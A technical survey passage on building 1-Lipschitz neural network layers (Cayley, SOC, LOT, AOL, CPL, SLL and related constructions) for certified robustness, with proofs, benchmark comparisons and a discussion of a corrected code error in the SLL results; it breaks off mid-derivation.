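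In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) showed that if a network with spectral norms of at most 1 has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, each weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. Requiring orthonormal weights therefore excludes none of the functions such networks can represent. They also compared orthonormal weights with spectral normalization by estimating the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between generated and real MNIST digits. A 1-Lipschitz network can give a lower bound on this distance, and a more expressive network gives a higher bound. The same architecture reached 1.36 with spectral normalization and 2.16 with orthonormal weights.

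### Maps from free parameters to orthogonal matrices

The Cayley transform starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, which is one with $A^\top=-A$. Any square parameter matrix $\theta$ provides one through $A=\theta-\theta^\top$. The transform is

$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists. Skew-symmetry makes $v^\top Av=0$ for every real vector $v$, so $(I+A)v=0$ implies $\|v\|^2=v^\top(I+A)v=0$. Transposition turns $I+A$ into $I-A$ and vice versa, and the two matrices commute. Therefore

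$$Q^\top Q=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}=(I-A)^{-1}(I-A)(I+A)(I+A)^{-1}=I.$$

In two dimensions, $A$ has a single free entry $a$, and $Q$ is a rotation through an angle of size $2\arctan|a|$, which is always less than 180 degrees. In general, the Cayley transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of $-1$, which rules out all reflections. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, point out that multiplying $Q$ by a diagonal matrix with entries of $\pm 1$ can produce these matrices. But gradient descent cannot choose the signs, and random signs did not improve their results.

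A version for matrices with more rows than columns appears in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025). Split the parameters into a square block $U$ and a remaining block $V$, and set

$$A=U-U^\top+V^\top V,\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}(I+A)^{-1}(I-A)\\-2V(I+A)^{-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $Q$ are orthonormal because $(I-A)^\top(I-A)+4V^\top V=(I+A)^\top(I+A)$.

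The matrix exponential also turns skew-symmetric matrices into orthogonal ones:

$$\exp(A)=I+A+\frac{A^2}{2!}+\frac{A^3}{3!}+\cdots.$$

The exponential $\exp(A)$ of a skew-symmetric matrix $A$ is orthogonal because its transpose, $\exp(-A)$, is also its inverse. In two dimensions it is a rotation by $a$, the off-diagonal entry of $A$, so it includes the half-turn that the Cayley transform misses, but no reflections. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, built the SOC layer on this map. In practice the exponential series must be truncated, and they proved that keeping $k$ terms leaves an error of at most $\|A\|^k/k!$. The norms in their trained networks stayed below 1.8, so the 12 terms they used for evaluation kept the error to about $2.4\times10^{-6}$ per layer. During training they kept only six terms, which allows an error of up to 0.047 by the same formula but is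 harmless as long as certification uses the longer series.

*LOT* (2022), short for layer-wise orthogonal training, instead uses the inverse square root of a matrix:

$$Q=\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}.$$

If $\theta$ has no zero singular value, this map sets all its singular values to 1 and leaves its singular directions alone. Newton's method computes the inverse square root by repeated multiplication. After rescaling $\theta$ so that its norm is at most 1, start with $Y_0=\theta^\top\theta$ and $Z_0=I$, and repeat

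$$Y_{i+1}=\tfrac12Y_i(3I-Z_iY_i),\qquad Z_{i+1}=\tfrac12(3I-Z_iY_i)Z_i.$$

The matrices $Z_i$ converge to $(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) gives this limit for $Y_i$, but $Y_i$ converges to $(\theta^\top\theta)^{1/2}$.

Each step changes a singular value $s$ of $\theta Z_i$ to $\frac12s(3-s^2)$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. A value that starts at or below 1 never rises above 1, so in exact arithmetic the layer still satisfies the bound if the iteration stops early, though it shrinks some vectors slightly. Anil and colleagues orthogonalized their matrices with the Björck–Bowie algorithm, whose simplest form changes singular values in the same way. They ran two or three steps during training and 15 or more at the end.

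A newer layer, BRO, uses a block reflector. Brau and colleagues list its formula as

$$Q=I-2P,\qquad P=\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top.$$

The matrix $P$ projects vectors onto the space spanned by the columns of $\theta$. It is symmetric and satisfies $P^2=P$, so $Q^\top Q=I-4P+4P^2=I$. The layer reverses the part of a vector that lies in this space and leaves the rest unchanged. $\theta$ needs fewer columns than rows, since an invertible square $\theta$ would always give $Q=-I$. Unlike the exponential, the formula needs no infinite series, but it produces only symmetric matrices, so a single BRO matrix cannot represent a quarter-turn.

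### AOL: rescaling without orthogonalizing

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid both inverses and iterations. Their AOL layer multiplies each column of an arbitrary matrix $\theta$ by a number computed from the inner products of the columns. With $M=\theta^\top\theta$, the weight matrix is

$$W=\theta D,\qquad D_{ii}=\Big(\sum_j|M_{ij}|\Big)^{-1/2},$$

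where $D$ is diagonal and $D_{ii}=0$ if the sum is zero. To prove that $\|W\|\le1$, take any vector $w$ and apply $2|w_iw_j|\le w_i^2+w_j^2$:

$$w^\top Mw\ \le\ \sum_{i,j}|M_{ij}||w_i||w_j|\ \le\ \sum_{i,j}\tfrac12|M_{ij}|(w_i^2+w_j^2)\ =\ \sum_i\Big(\sum_j|M_{ij}|\Big)w_i^2.$$

The last equality uses the symmetry of $M$. Substituting $w=Dv$ makes the left side $\|\theta Dv\|^2$, and each factor $D_{ii}^2$ on the right cancels the sum beside it, so the inequality becomes $\|Wv\|^2\le\|v\|^2$.

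If the columns of $\theta$ are orthogonal and nonzero, $M$ is diagonal and $W$ has orthonormal columns. Otherwise the rescaling can shrink the matrix more than necessary. For three unit columns 120 degrees apart in the plane, every row of $|M|$ sums to $1+\frac12+\frac12=2$, so AOL divides the matrix by $\sqrt2$. The spectral norm falls from 1.22 to 0.87, although 1 would be allowed. Prach and Lampert argue that training corrects much of this excess shrinkage, since matrices far from orthogonal produce a smaller range of outputs and therefore a higher loss. They found that the learned matrices were close to orthogonal.

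### From matrices to convolutions

Image classifiers consist largely of convolutions, which slide a small kernel of weights over the image and compute each output pixel from the pixels around it. A convolution is a linear map, and for a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels (64 numbers per pixel), its matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. Orthogonalizing the kernel's small array of weights does not make this large matrix orthogonal, because the patches of the image that the kernel covers overlap.

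The Fourier transform breaks the large matrix into small ones if the convolution is circular, so that a kernel running off one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge. For an $n$-by-$n$ image with $c$ channels, let a hat denote the discrete Fourier transform over the image plane. Then

$$\hat y_\omega=\hat\theta_\omega\,\hat x_\omega$$

for each of the $n^2$ frequencies $\omega$, where $\hat\theta_\omega$ is a complex $c$-by-$c$ matrix. With suitable scaling the Fourier transform preserves lengths. The spectral norm of the convolution is therefore the largest norm among the matrices $\hat\theta_\omega$, and the convolution is orthogonal exactly when every $\hat\theta_\omega$ is unitary, the complex counterpart of orthogonal.

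Trockman and Kolter apply the Cayley transform separately at each frequency, with the conjugate transpose in place of the transpose. For the 32-by-32 image with 64 channels, the layer inverts 1,024 matrices of size 64 instead of one matrix of size 65,536. This takes on the order of $n^2c^3$ operations rather than $n^6c^3$, about a million times fewer. In their tests on random inputs, the layer changed the length of a vector by at most one part in 100,000.

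The amount of computation still grows with the size of the image. This kind of orthogonal convolution also generally has a kernel as large as the image, so the network keeps computing Fourier transforms even after training. Circular padding also joins opposite edges of a photograph, though Trockman and Kolter expect this to do little harm when the subject is near the centre. *LOT* surrounds the image with zeros before the transform and crops the result. Adding zeros preserves length and cropping can only reduce it, so the Lipschitz bound still holds even where the layer is no longer exactly orthogonal.

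Other methods work on the kernel directly. Rotating a kernel by 180 degrees and exchanging its input and output channels transposes the large matrix, and this remains true with the usual zero padding. Singla and Feizi subtract the transformed kernel from the original to obtain a kernel $L$ with a skew-symmetric matrix. They then compute the exponential by repeated convolution:

$$x+L*x+\frac{L*L*x}{2!}+\cdots.$$

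The layer needs no Fourier transform, but it applies several convolutions to every input, both in training and in use. *Orthogonium* (2026), which describes a software library for such layers, shows how to combine the series into a single kernel in advance. With twelve terms, a 3-by-3 kernel would become 23-by-23, and the speedup is limited in practice because convolution software works best with small kernels.

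BCOP, an older layer, builds an ordinary small kernel from several matrices that it orthogonalizes with the Björck–Bowie algorithm. AOL computes one scaling factor per channel by convolving the kernel with itself, and the amount of computation does not depend on the image size. Both produce a fixed kernel, so after training their convolutions are as fast as ordinary ones.

Trockman and Kolter compared several of these approaches in the same small CIFAR-10 network. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 59.2% with Cayley layers, 58.3% with BCOP and 55.7% with spectral normalization. A method that orthogonalizes only the kernel's own weights, which bounds the convolution without making it orthogonal, reached 57.5%. Just over half of the Cayley layers' gain over spectral normalization therefore did not require exact orthogonality. Trockman and Kolter suggested that control over the Lipschitz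 bound may matter more than exact orthogonality, but noted that their networks were too shallow to properly test the benefit of preserving gradients.

### Why ReLU cannot produce the absolute value

Orthogonal matrices preserve the gradient's norm, but ReLU can reduce it by setting some components to zero. This limits the functions that a network with norm-bounded weights can represent. For example, a network with one input, one hidden ReLU layer and one output, $f(x)=\sum_iu_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_ix+b_i)$, with $\|w\|\le1$ and $\|u\|\le1$, can represent $c|x|$ only if $c\le\frac12$, even though $|x|$ is 1-Lipschitz. Neuron $i$ changes the slope at one point, where it adds $u_i|w_i|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the changes at any one point add up to at most $\|u\|\|w\|\le1$, and the slope of $c|x|$ rises by $2c$ at zero.

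The function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a one-hidden-layer ReLU network whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can reach only half its height. Dividing both weight matrices of the two-neuron network for $|x|$ by $\sqrt2$ meets this constraint and gives $|x|/2$.

Anil and colleagues studied networks of any depth in which every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and the activation is 1-Lipschitz, nondecreasing and applied to each neuron separately. They proved that if such a network has a single output whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. A ReLU neuron passes on the gradient only when it is active, so every neuron that affects the output would have to be active almost everywhere, and a ReLU that is always active is linear. The theorem also covers tanh and the sigmoid, and it implies that no such network can compute $|x|$,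 whatever its depth.

MaxMin removes this obstacle because sorting preserves the length of gradients. For example, a MaxMin network can compute $|x|$ with two weight matrices of norm 1. The first matrix, $(1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$, produces the hidden values $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$. MaxMin sorts them into $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$, and the output weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ combine these into $|x|$.

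The performance gap between activation functions grows in higher dimensions. Anil and colleagues trained networks on a 128-dimensional task whose optimal solution is a cone, with an optimal objective value of 1. ReLU networks reached 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven, while MaxMin networks reached 0.87 and 0.95. Sorting all the neurons in a layer gave 1.00 at both depths, although they found that full sorting is often harder to train.

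Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, but under a different constraint. Their proof limits the sum of absolute weights in each row of the later matrices, and it stacks two networks to take the maximum of their outputs. Stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce a matrix with a larger spectral norm, so the argument fails for the Euclidean constraint that image certificates use. They left that case open. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) avoids the restriction on ReLU by using residual layers, each of which adds a correction to its input. ReLU networks built from these layers can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set.

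### N-activations

Sorting does not remove every restriction. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a simple function of one variable that no layerwise 1-Lipschitz MaxMin network can represent exactly. Its graph looks like the letter N:

$$\mathcal N(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\le-\frac12\\ -x & -\frac12\le x\le\frac12\\ x-1 & x\ge\frac12.\end{cases}$$

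MaxMin is equivalent to a rotation or reflection, followed by an absolute value on one of the two coordinates and another such orthogonal map, so it is enough to study networks that use absolute values. Up to the first absolute value that has any effect, the network is linear, and one of its coordinates changes at some nonzero rate $\theta_t$. Suppose two inputs are a distance $\delta$ apart and their midpoint is where this coordinate is zero. The absolute value then makes the coordinate equal for both inputs. Later 1-Lipschitz layers cannot increase the remaining distance, so the outputs differ by at most $\sqrt{1-\theta_t^2}\,\delta$. But $\mathcal N$ changes by $\delta-2$ over a long interval, which exceeds this limit once $\delta$ is large enough.

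Prach and Lampert proposed the N-activation, which has two trainable bends at $\theta_1\le\theta_2$, with slope $-1$ between them and slope 1 elsewhere. It is the identity when both bends are at zero, and it acts as an absolute value when one bend moves far away. They proved that networks with this activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable with finitely many pieces. Two neurons per layer and $k+5$ linear layers suffice for a function with $k$ bends.

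The impossibility proof relies on arbitrarily long intervals, but pixel values are bounded, so Prach and Lampert also trained small networks to fit $\mathcal N$ between $-3$ and 3. The MaxMin networks still failed visibly, while those with N-activations succeeded. In image classification, the two activations performed almost equally. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was higher with N-activations in seven of nine combinations of dataset and layer type, but the largest gain was 0.9 percentage points and the largest loss was 0.6. The starting values of the bends had a much larger effect. With AOL layers on CIFAR-10, initializing every N-activation as the identity lowered certified accuracy from 60.7% to 51.2%. These classifiers do not seem to be limited by a lack of expressive activations.

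### Seven layers under equal time limits

Researchers usually test a new layer with their own architecture and computing budget, which makes accuracies from different papers hard to compare. In 2024 Prach and colleagues tested seven layers with the same convolutional architecture, loss function and MaxMin activations. The layers were AOL, BCOP, Cayley, LOT and SOC, plus two residual layers, CPL and SLL. They trained networks of four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, for 2, 10 or 24 hours each on one A100 graphics processor. For each configuration, they used 16 trial runs to choose the learning rate and weight decay.

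The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours, using the best network size for each entry. Imagenette is a ten-class selection of larger photographs from ImageNet. The cost column gives the order of the computation needed to prepare one layer's weights at each training step, for $c$ channels, an $s$-by-$s$ image, a $k$-by-$k$ kernel and $t$ internal iterations.

| Layer | Cost of preparing weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
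|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | $c^2k^2t$ | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | $s^2c^2k^2$ | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | $s^2c^3t$ | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | not reported |
| SLL | $c^3k^4$ | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | $c^3k^4$ | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | $c^3k(t+k^2)$ | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | $s^2c^3$ | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

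Each pass through the training data took only slightly longer with CPL than with ordinary convolutions, and about three times as long with SOC. Cayley, LOT and BCOP were much slower. LOT also needed so much memory that its largest network did not fit on an 80 GB processor. After training, AOL and BCOP ran as fast as ordinary convolutions, while SOC still had to apply its series to every image. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL as the best overall compromise, SOC where computing time is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP where fast predictions matter most.

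These rankings apply to training limited to one day on one processor. The medium-sized networks usually did best because the largest ones completed fewer passes through the data in that time. The comparison also predates BRO.

Orthogonality does not explain the ranking. Cayley and BCOP layers are orthogonal but came near the bottom, and CPL came near the top even though it can shrink gradients. Prach and colleagues found no sign that the contractive layers suffered from vanishing gradients. They attribute the differences mainly to skip connections, which carry a layer's input directly to its output. CPL and SLL have one by design, and the series in SOC begins with $x$ itself. The explanation fits SOC and CPL better than SLL, which trailed AOL on three of the four datasets. It agrees with an earlier result from Singla and Feizi, who trained SOC and BCOP networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-10.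 With five convolutional layers, SOC had a certified accuracy of 59.2% and BCOP 58.0%. With 40 layers, SOC fell to 54.4% and BCOP to 38.9%.

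## Residual layers derived from a one-layer semidefinite condition

If the correction $F$ in a residual layer $x+F(x)$ has Lipschitz bound $L$, the triangle inequality gives the whole layer only the bound $1+L$, which is above 1 for any correction that depends on the input. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found a form of correction that never increases distances. Their convex potential layer, or CPL, is

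$$h(x)=x-\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W\sigma(W^\top x+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU or another activation with slope between 0 and 1.

### CPL as a gradient step

Let $\varphi$ be a function whose derivative is $\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ never decreases, $\varphi$ is convex, and so is $f(x)=\sum_i\varphi(w_i^\top x+b_i)$, where the $w_i$ are the columns of $W$. The gradient of $f$ is $W\sigma(W^\top x+b)$, so CPL is one step of gradient descent on $f$ with step size $2/\|W\|^2$.

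If two points $x$ and $z$ move continuously downhill on $f$, the distance between them cannot grow, since convexity gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|x-z\|^2=-2\,(x-z)^\top\big(\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(z)\big)\le0.$$

A step of finite length can overshoot, however. On $f(x)=x^2/2$, a step of size 3 sends $x$ to $-2x$ and doubles every distance. The slope restriction shows how long a step can safely be. Write $\Delta v=W^\top\Delta x$ for the change entering the neurons and $\Delta z$ for the change leaving them. With step size $\tau$,

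$$\|\Delta h\|^2=\|\Delta x\|^2-2\tau\,\Delta v^\top\Delta z+\tau^2\|W\Delta z\|^2\ \le\ \|\Delta x\|^2-\tau\big(2-\tau\|W\|^2\big)\|\Delta z\|^2.$$

The inequality uses $\Delta v^\top\Delta z\ge\|\Delta z\|^2$, which is the slope restriction summed over the neurons. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if $\tau\le2/\|W\|^2$, and CPL uses the largest allowed step, $\tau=2/\|W\|^2$.

In one dimension, with $W=1$, $b=0$ and ReLU, the layer computes

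$$x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|.$$

A single ReLU neuron with a skip connection can thus produce the absolute value without scaling it down, up to a sign that the next layer can reverse. Without skip connections, ReLU layers of spectral norm at most 1 cannot do this at any depth. In higher dimensions, a CPL with one neuron fixes the points on one side of a hyperplane and reflects the others across it, so gradients keep their length. With several neurons, the layer can shrink gradients. Where all neurons are active, each singular value $s$ of $W$ gives the layer's derivative an eigenvalue $1-2s^2/\|W\|^2$, which is zero if $s=\|W\|/\sqrt2$.

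Two of the orthogonal layers can be derived from the differential equation $dx/dt=Ax$ with $A$ skew-symmetric, which keeps the distances between points constant. Solving it exactly gives the matrix exponential used in SOC, and approximating the solution with the midpoint rule gives the Cayley transform. The Euler step $x+Ax$ does not preserve distances, because it increases the squared distance between two points by $\|A\Delta x\|^2$, where $\Delta x$ is their difference.

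CPL requires the spectral norm of every weight matrix. Meunier and colleagues estimate it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W$ and its transpose. They run one iteration per training step, since the weights change slowly, and 100 for evaluation. The estimates approach the norm from below, so stopping too early makes the layer's step too large and the certificate invalid.

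Meunier and colleagues' largest network has 120 convolutional and 15 fully connected CPLs. On CIFAR-10 it reached a certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 36/255, compared with 62.7% for a 20-layer SOC network that they trained. On CIFAR-100 it was slightly behind, with 33.4% against 34.4%. CPL did better under attack. At a perturbation size of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, even the smallest CPL network was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than a 10-layer SOC network. Meunier and colleagues suggest that CPL networks shrink distances more than their Lipschitz bounds guarantee, which would make the certified radii smaller than necessary.

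### The condition for one layer

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derived CPL again from semidefinite programming. They considered layers of the form

$$h(x)=Hx+G\sigma(W^\top x+b)$$

and applied the LipSDP argument to a single layer. To prove that $h$ has Lipschitz bound $\gamma$, it is enough to find a diagonal multiplier $\Lambda$ with nonnegative entries such that

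$$\gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|H\Delta x+G\Delta z\|^2\ \ge\ 2\,\Delta z^\top\Lambda(W^\top\Delta x-\Delta z)$$

for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. In matrix form, this is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\gamma^2I & -W\Lambda\\ -\Lambda W^\top & 2\Lambda\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}H^\top\\ G^\top\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}H & G\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

With $H=0$ the condition is LipSDP for one hidden layer. For a residual layer with bound 1, set $H=I$ and $\gamma=1$. The upper-left block of the difference is then zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero block on its diagonal must also have zeros in the rest of those rows and columns, so $G=-W\Lambda$. What remains is

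$$2\Lambda-\Lambda W^\top W\Lambda\succeq0.$$

A neuron with $\lambda_i=0$ has no effect on the output, so assume that all the $\lambda_i$ are positive and write $T=2\Lambda^{-1}$. Multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ on both sides turns the condition into $T-W^\top W\succeq0$, and the layer becomes

$$h(x)=x-2WT^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x+b).$$

Araujo and colleagues call this an SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL. The minus sign and the use of the same matrix $W$ before and after the activation follow from the condition. The designer chooses only $W$, the bias and a large enough diagonal matrix $T$.

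The derivation requires an activation with slope between 0 and 1, so MaxMin cannot replace ReLU inside the layer. Using the absolute value, for example, can break the layer's Lipschitz bound, since $x-2|x|$ has slope 3 for negative $x$.

### Choosing T

The condition $W^\top W\preceq T$, which means that $T-W^\top W$ is positive semidefinite, also makes the linear layer $WT^{-1/2}x+b$ 1-Lipschitz, because

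$$\|WT^{-1/2}\Delta x\|^2=\Delta x^\top T^{-1/2}W^\top WT^{-1/2}\Delta x\le\|\Delta x\|^2.$$

Each formula for $T$ therefore gives one linear and one residual layer, and several known layers turn out to be special cases.

| Diagonal matrix $T$ | Linear layer $WT^{-1/2}x+b$ | Residual layer $x-2WT^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x+b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\|W\|^2I$ | spectral normalization | CPL |
| $I$, with $W^\top W=I$ | orthogonal layer | residual layer with orthonormal weights |
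| $T_{ii}=\sum_j\lvert W^\top W\rvert_{ij}$ | AOL | residual version of AOL |
| $T_{ii}=\sum_j\lvert W^\top W\rvert_{ij}\,q_j/q_i$ | AOL with trainable scales | SLL as used in the experiments |

The choice of $T$ matters most when neurons have weights of very different sizes. Suppose $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,0.1)$, with ReLU and no bias. CPL divides both corrections by the largest squared singular value, so the second coordinate becomes $x_2-0.02\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is almost the identity. The AOL-style choice, $T=\mathrm{diag}(1,0.01)$, turns each coordinate $x_i$ into $-|x_i|$.

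The last row of the table adds a trainable positive number $q_i$ for each neuron. Its proof is a weighted version of the one for AOL, with the inequality

$$2|w_iw_j|\le\frac{q_j}{q_i}w_i^2+\frac{q_i}{q_j}w_j^2$$

in place of $2|w_iw_j|\le w_i^2+w_j^2$. Araujo and colleagues present the resulting layer as an extension of CPL, but it does not include every CPL. For three unit columns 120 degrees apart, CPL uses $T=1.5I$. No choice of the $q_i$ can bring all three entries of the SLL matrix below 2, because the largest eigenvalue of $|W^\top W|$ is 2. SLL adapts to each neuron without computing a spectral norm, but it can make the correction smaller than the condition requires.

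### The SLL experiments and their correction

Araujo and colleagues trained SLL networks on CIFAR-10 using the architectures of the CPL paper, with 41 million to 236 million parameters. They originally reported higher certified accuracy than AOL and CPL at every radius. Kai Hu and colleagues then found an error in the code, and the October 2023 version of the SLL paper corrects it in Appendix D.

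The code had replaced the ratio $q_j/q_i$ with $q_j/(q_i+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, to avoid division by zero. This makes the entries of $T$ too small, so the layer is no longer guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. The effect is negligible when $q_i$ is much larger than $\epsilon$ but severe otherwise. For example, with a single neuron where $W=1$ and $q=\epsilon$, the code would give $T=\frac12$ and the layer $x-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which has slope $-3$ for positive inputs.

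The corrected version uses $e^{q_j}/e^{q_i}$, which needs no added constant. Training with the old formula and removing $\epsilon$ before certification gave similar results. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies, and its corrected rows use the exponential version.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL Small, original | 71.2% | 62.6% | 53.8% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
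| SLL Small, corrected | 71.5% | 62.8% | 53.7% | 45.2% | 19.4% |
| SLL X-Large, original | 73.3% | 65.8% | 58.4% | 51.3% | 27.3% |
| SLL X-Large, corrected | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 20.6% |
| AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| CPL X-Large | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% | not reported |

The correction hardly changes the small network, but the largest one loses 4.2 percentage points at 108/255 and 6.7 at radius 1. This removes most of the benefit that larger SLL networks originally showed at these radii. After the correction, AOL is ahead on CIFAR-10 at every radius from 72/255 upwards. On CIFAR-100, the largest SLL network still beats AOL, by 36.7% to 33.7% at 36/255 and 22.2% to 20.7% at 108/255.

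The main tables of the updated paper still contain the original numbers, and Appendix D has no corrected results for Tiny-ImageNet. The published figure of 23.2% at 36/255 on that dataset therefore comes from the faulty code. Wang and Manchester's comparison with sandwich layers also uses the original SLL numbers.

SLL still leads CPL by a large margin at 108/255 after the correction, but the layers may not be the cause. Araujo and colleagues trained SLL for 1,000 epochs, while Meunier and colleagues trained CPL for 200 with a different loss function. When Prach and colleagues compared the two under equal conditions, CPL had higher certified accuracy on all four datasets.

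### What scaled SLL leaves out

The condition of Araujo and colleagues applies to one layer at a time. A deep SLL network has Lipschitz bound 1 because each of its layers does, so no layer can stretch distances, even if the next layer would always shrink them back. LipSDP instead couples all the layers in one inequality.

There is also a gap within a single layer once the desired bound is above 1. The usual way to obtain such a bound is to scale a 1-Lipschitz SLL layer $h_s$ and use $\gamma^ph_s(\gamma^qx)$ with nonnegative exponents that satisfy $p+q=1$. Wang and Manchester give a residual layer that satisfies the matrix inequality but does not have this form:

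$$h(x)=x+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.001\end{pmatrix}\sigma\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}x+b\right).$$

The first neuron ignores the input and only adds a constant. The second coordinate has a slope between 1 and 1.001, so the layer has Lipschitz bound $\gamma=1.001$. All the matrices are diagonal, so the matrix inequality splits into one condition per coordinate. With $c=\gamma^2-1=0.002001$, the conditions are

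$$\begin{pmatrix}c&-1\\-1&2\lambda_1-1\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad \begin{pmatrix}c&-0.001-\lambda_2\\-0.001-\lambda_2&2\lambda_2-0.000001\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The first holds for any $\lambda_1$ of about 250.4 or more. For the second, Wang and Manchester's choice $\lambda_2=\gamma^2-\gamma=0.001001$ makes the diagonal entries $c$ and the off-diagonal entries $-c$, so the matrix is positive semidefinite with one zero eigenvalue. Their paper has $\gamma I$ instead of $\gamma^2I$ in the upper-left block of the general inequality, and this value of $\lambda_2$ does not satisfy that printed version.

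In an SLL layer, the output weights of each neuron are a negative multiple of its input weights, so a neuron with zero input weights also has zero output weights. The first neuron in the example has zero input weights but output weight 1, so no choice of $T$ can produce these weights.

The example proves that scaled SLL misses some weight settings, which is weaker than missing the functions they compute. With ReLU and $b=0$, a scaled SLL layer with three neurons computes the same function, since

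$$x_1=1.001x_1-0.001\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+0.001\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$$

and

$$x_2+0.001\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)=1.001x_2+0.001\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

### Residual blocks with several inner layers

Ordinary residual networks usually have more than one layer inside each skip connection. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, extended the semidefinite condition to such blocks. With two inner layers, a block computes

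$$w_1=\sigma(C_1x+b_1),\qquad w_2=\sigma(C_2w_1+b_2),\qquad h(x)=Ax+Bw_2.$$

The slope inequalities for both layers give the condition

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}\gamma^2I-A^\top A&-C_1^\top\Lambda_1&-A^\top B\\-\Lambda_1C_1&2\Lambda_1&-C_2^\top\Lambda_2\\-B^\top A&-\Lambda_2C_2&2\Lambda_2-B^\top B\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The skip connection puts the blocks $-A^\top B$ and $-B^\top A$ in the corners, where the matrix for an ordinary feedforward network has zeros. With more inner layers, the matrix is still block-tridiagonal apart from these two corners.

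Juston and colleagues factor the matrix as $M=LDL^\top$. Here $L$ is lower triangular with identity blocks on its diagonal, and $D$ is block-diagonal. Since $v^\top Mv=(L^\top v)^\top D(L^\top v)$ and $L$ is invertible, $M$ is positive semidefinite exactly when every block of $D$ is. The blocks are successive Schur complements, beginning with

$$D_1=\gamma^2I-A^\top A,\qquad D_2=2\Lambda_1-\Lambda_1C_1D_1^{-1}C_1^\top\Lambda_1.$$

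The construction works through the blocks in order. It sets every $\Lambda_j$ to $I$, keeps $\|A\|$ below $\gamma$ and requires $\|C_jD_j^{-1/2}\|\le\sqrt2$, and the last block then limits the size of $B$. To keep a matrix below a given norm $\rho$, it uses the map

$$V\mapsto\rho\,V(\alpha I+V^\top V)^{-1/2},\qquad\alpha>0,$$

which turns a singular value $s$ into $\rho s/\sqrt{\alpha+s^2}$. Replacing the matrix square roots with Cholesky factors, which are triangular, reduces the cost of each one from about $\frac83n^3$ to $\frac13n^3$ operations for an $n$-by-$n$ matrix. Because $\|A\|$ must stay strictly below $\gamma$, a block with bound 1 cannot have the identity as its skip connection, as CPL and SLL do.

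According to the paper, the construction can produce all weights that satisfy the semidefinite condition, "up to measure-zero degeneracies". Fixing $\Lambda_j=I$ contradicts this. For example, the one-neuron function $2\sigma(x/2)$, with $A=0$ and $\gamma=1$, satisfies the condition with $\lambda=4$ but not with $\lambda=1$. With ReLU, this restriction excludes no functions, because rescaling the neurons gives the same function with weights that satisfy the condition for $\Lambda_j=I$. Tanh and the sigmoid do not allow this rescaling.

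A more serious problem affects the guarantee itself. For one inner layer, the last block should be

$$D_2=2\Lambda-B^\top B-(\Lambda C+B^\top A)\,D_1^{-1}(\Lambda C+B^\top A)^\top,$$

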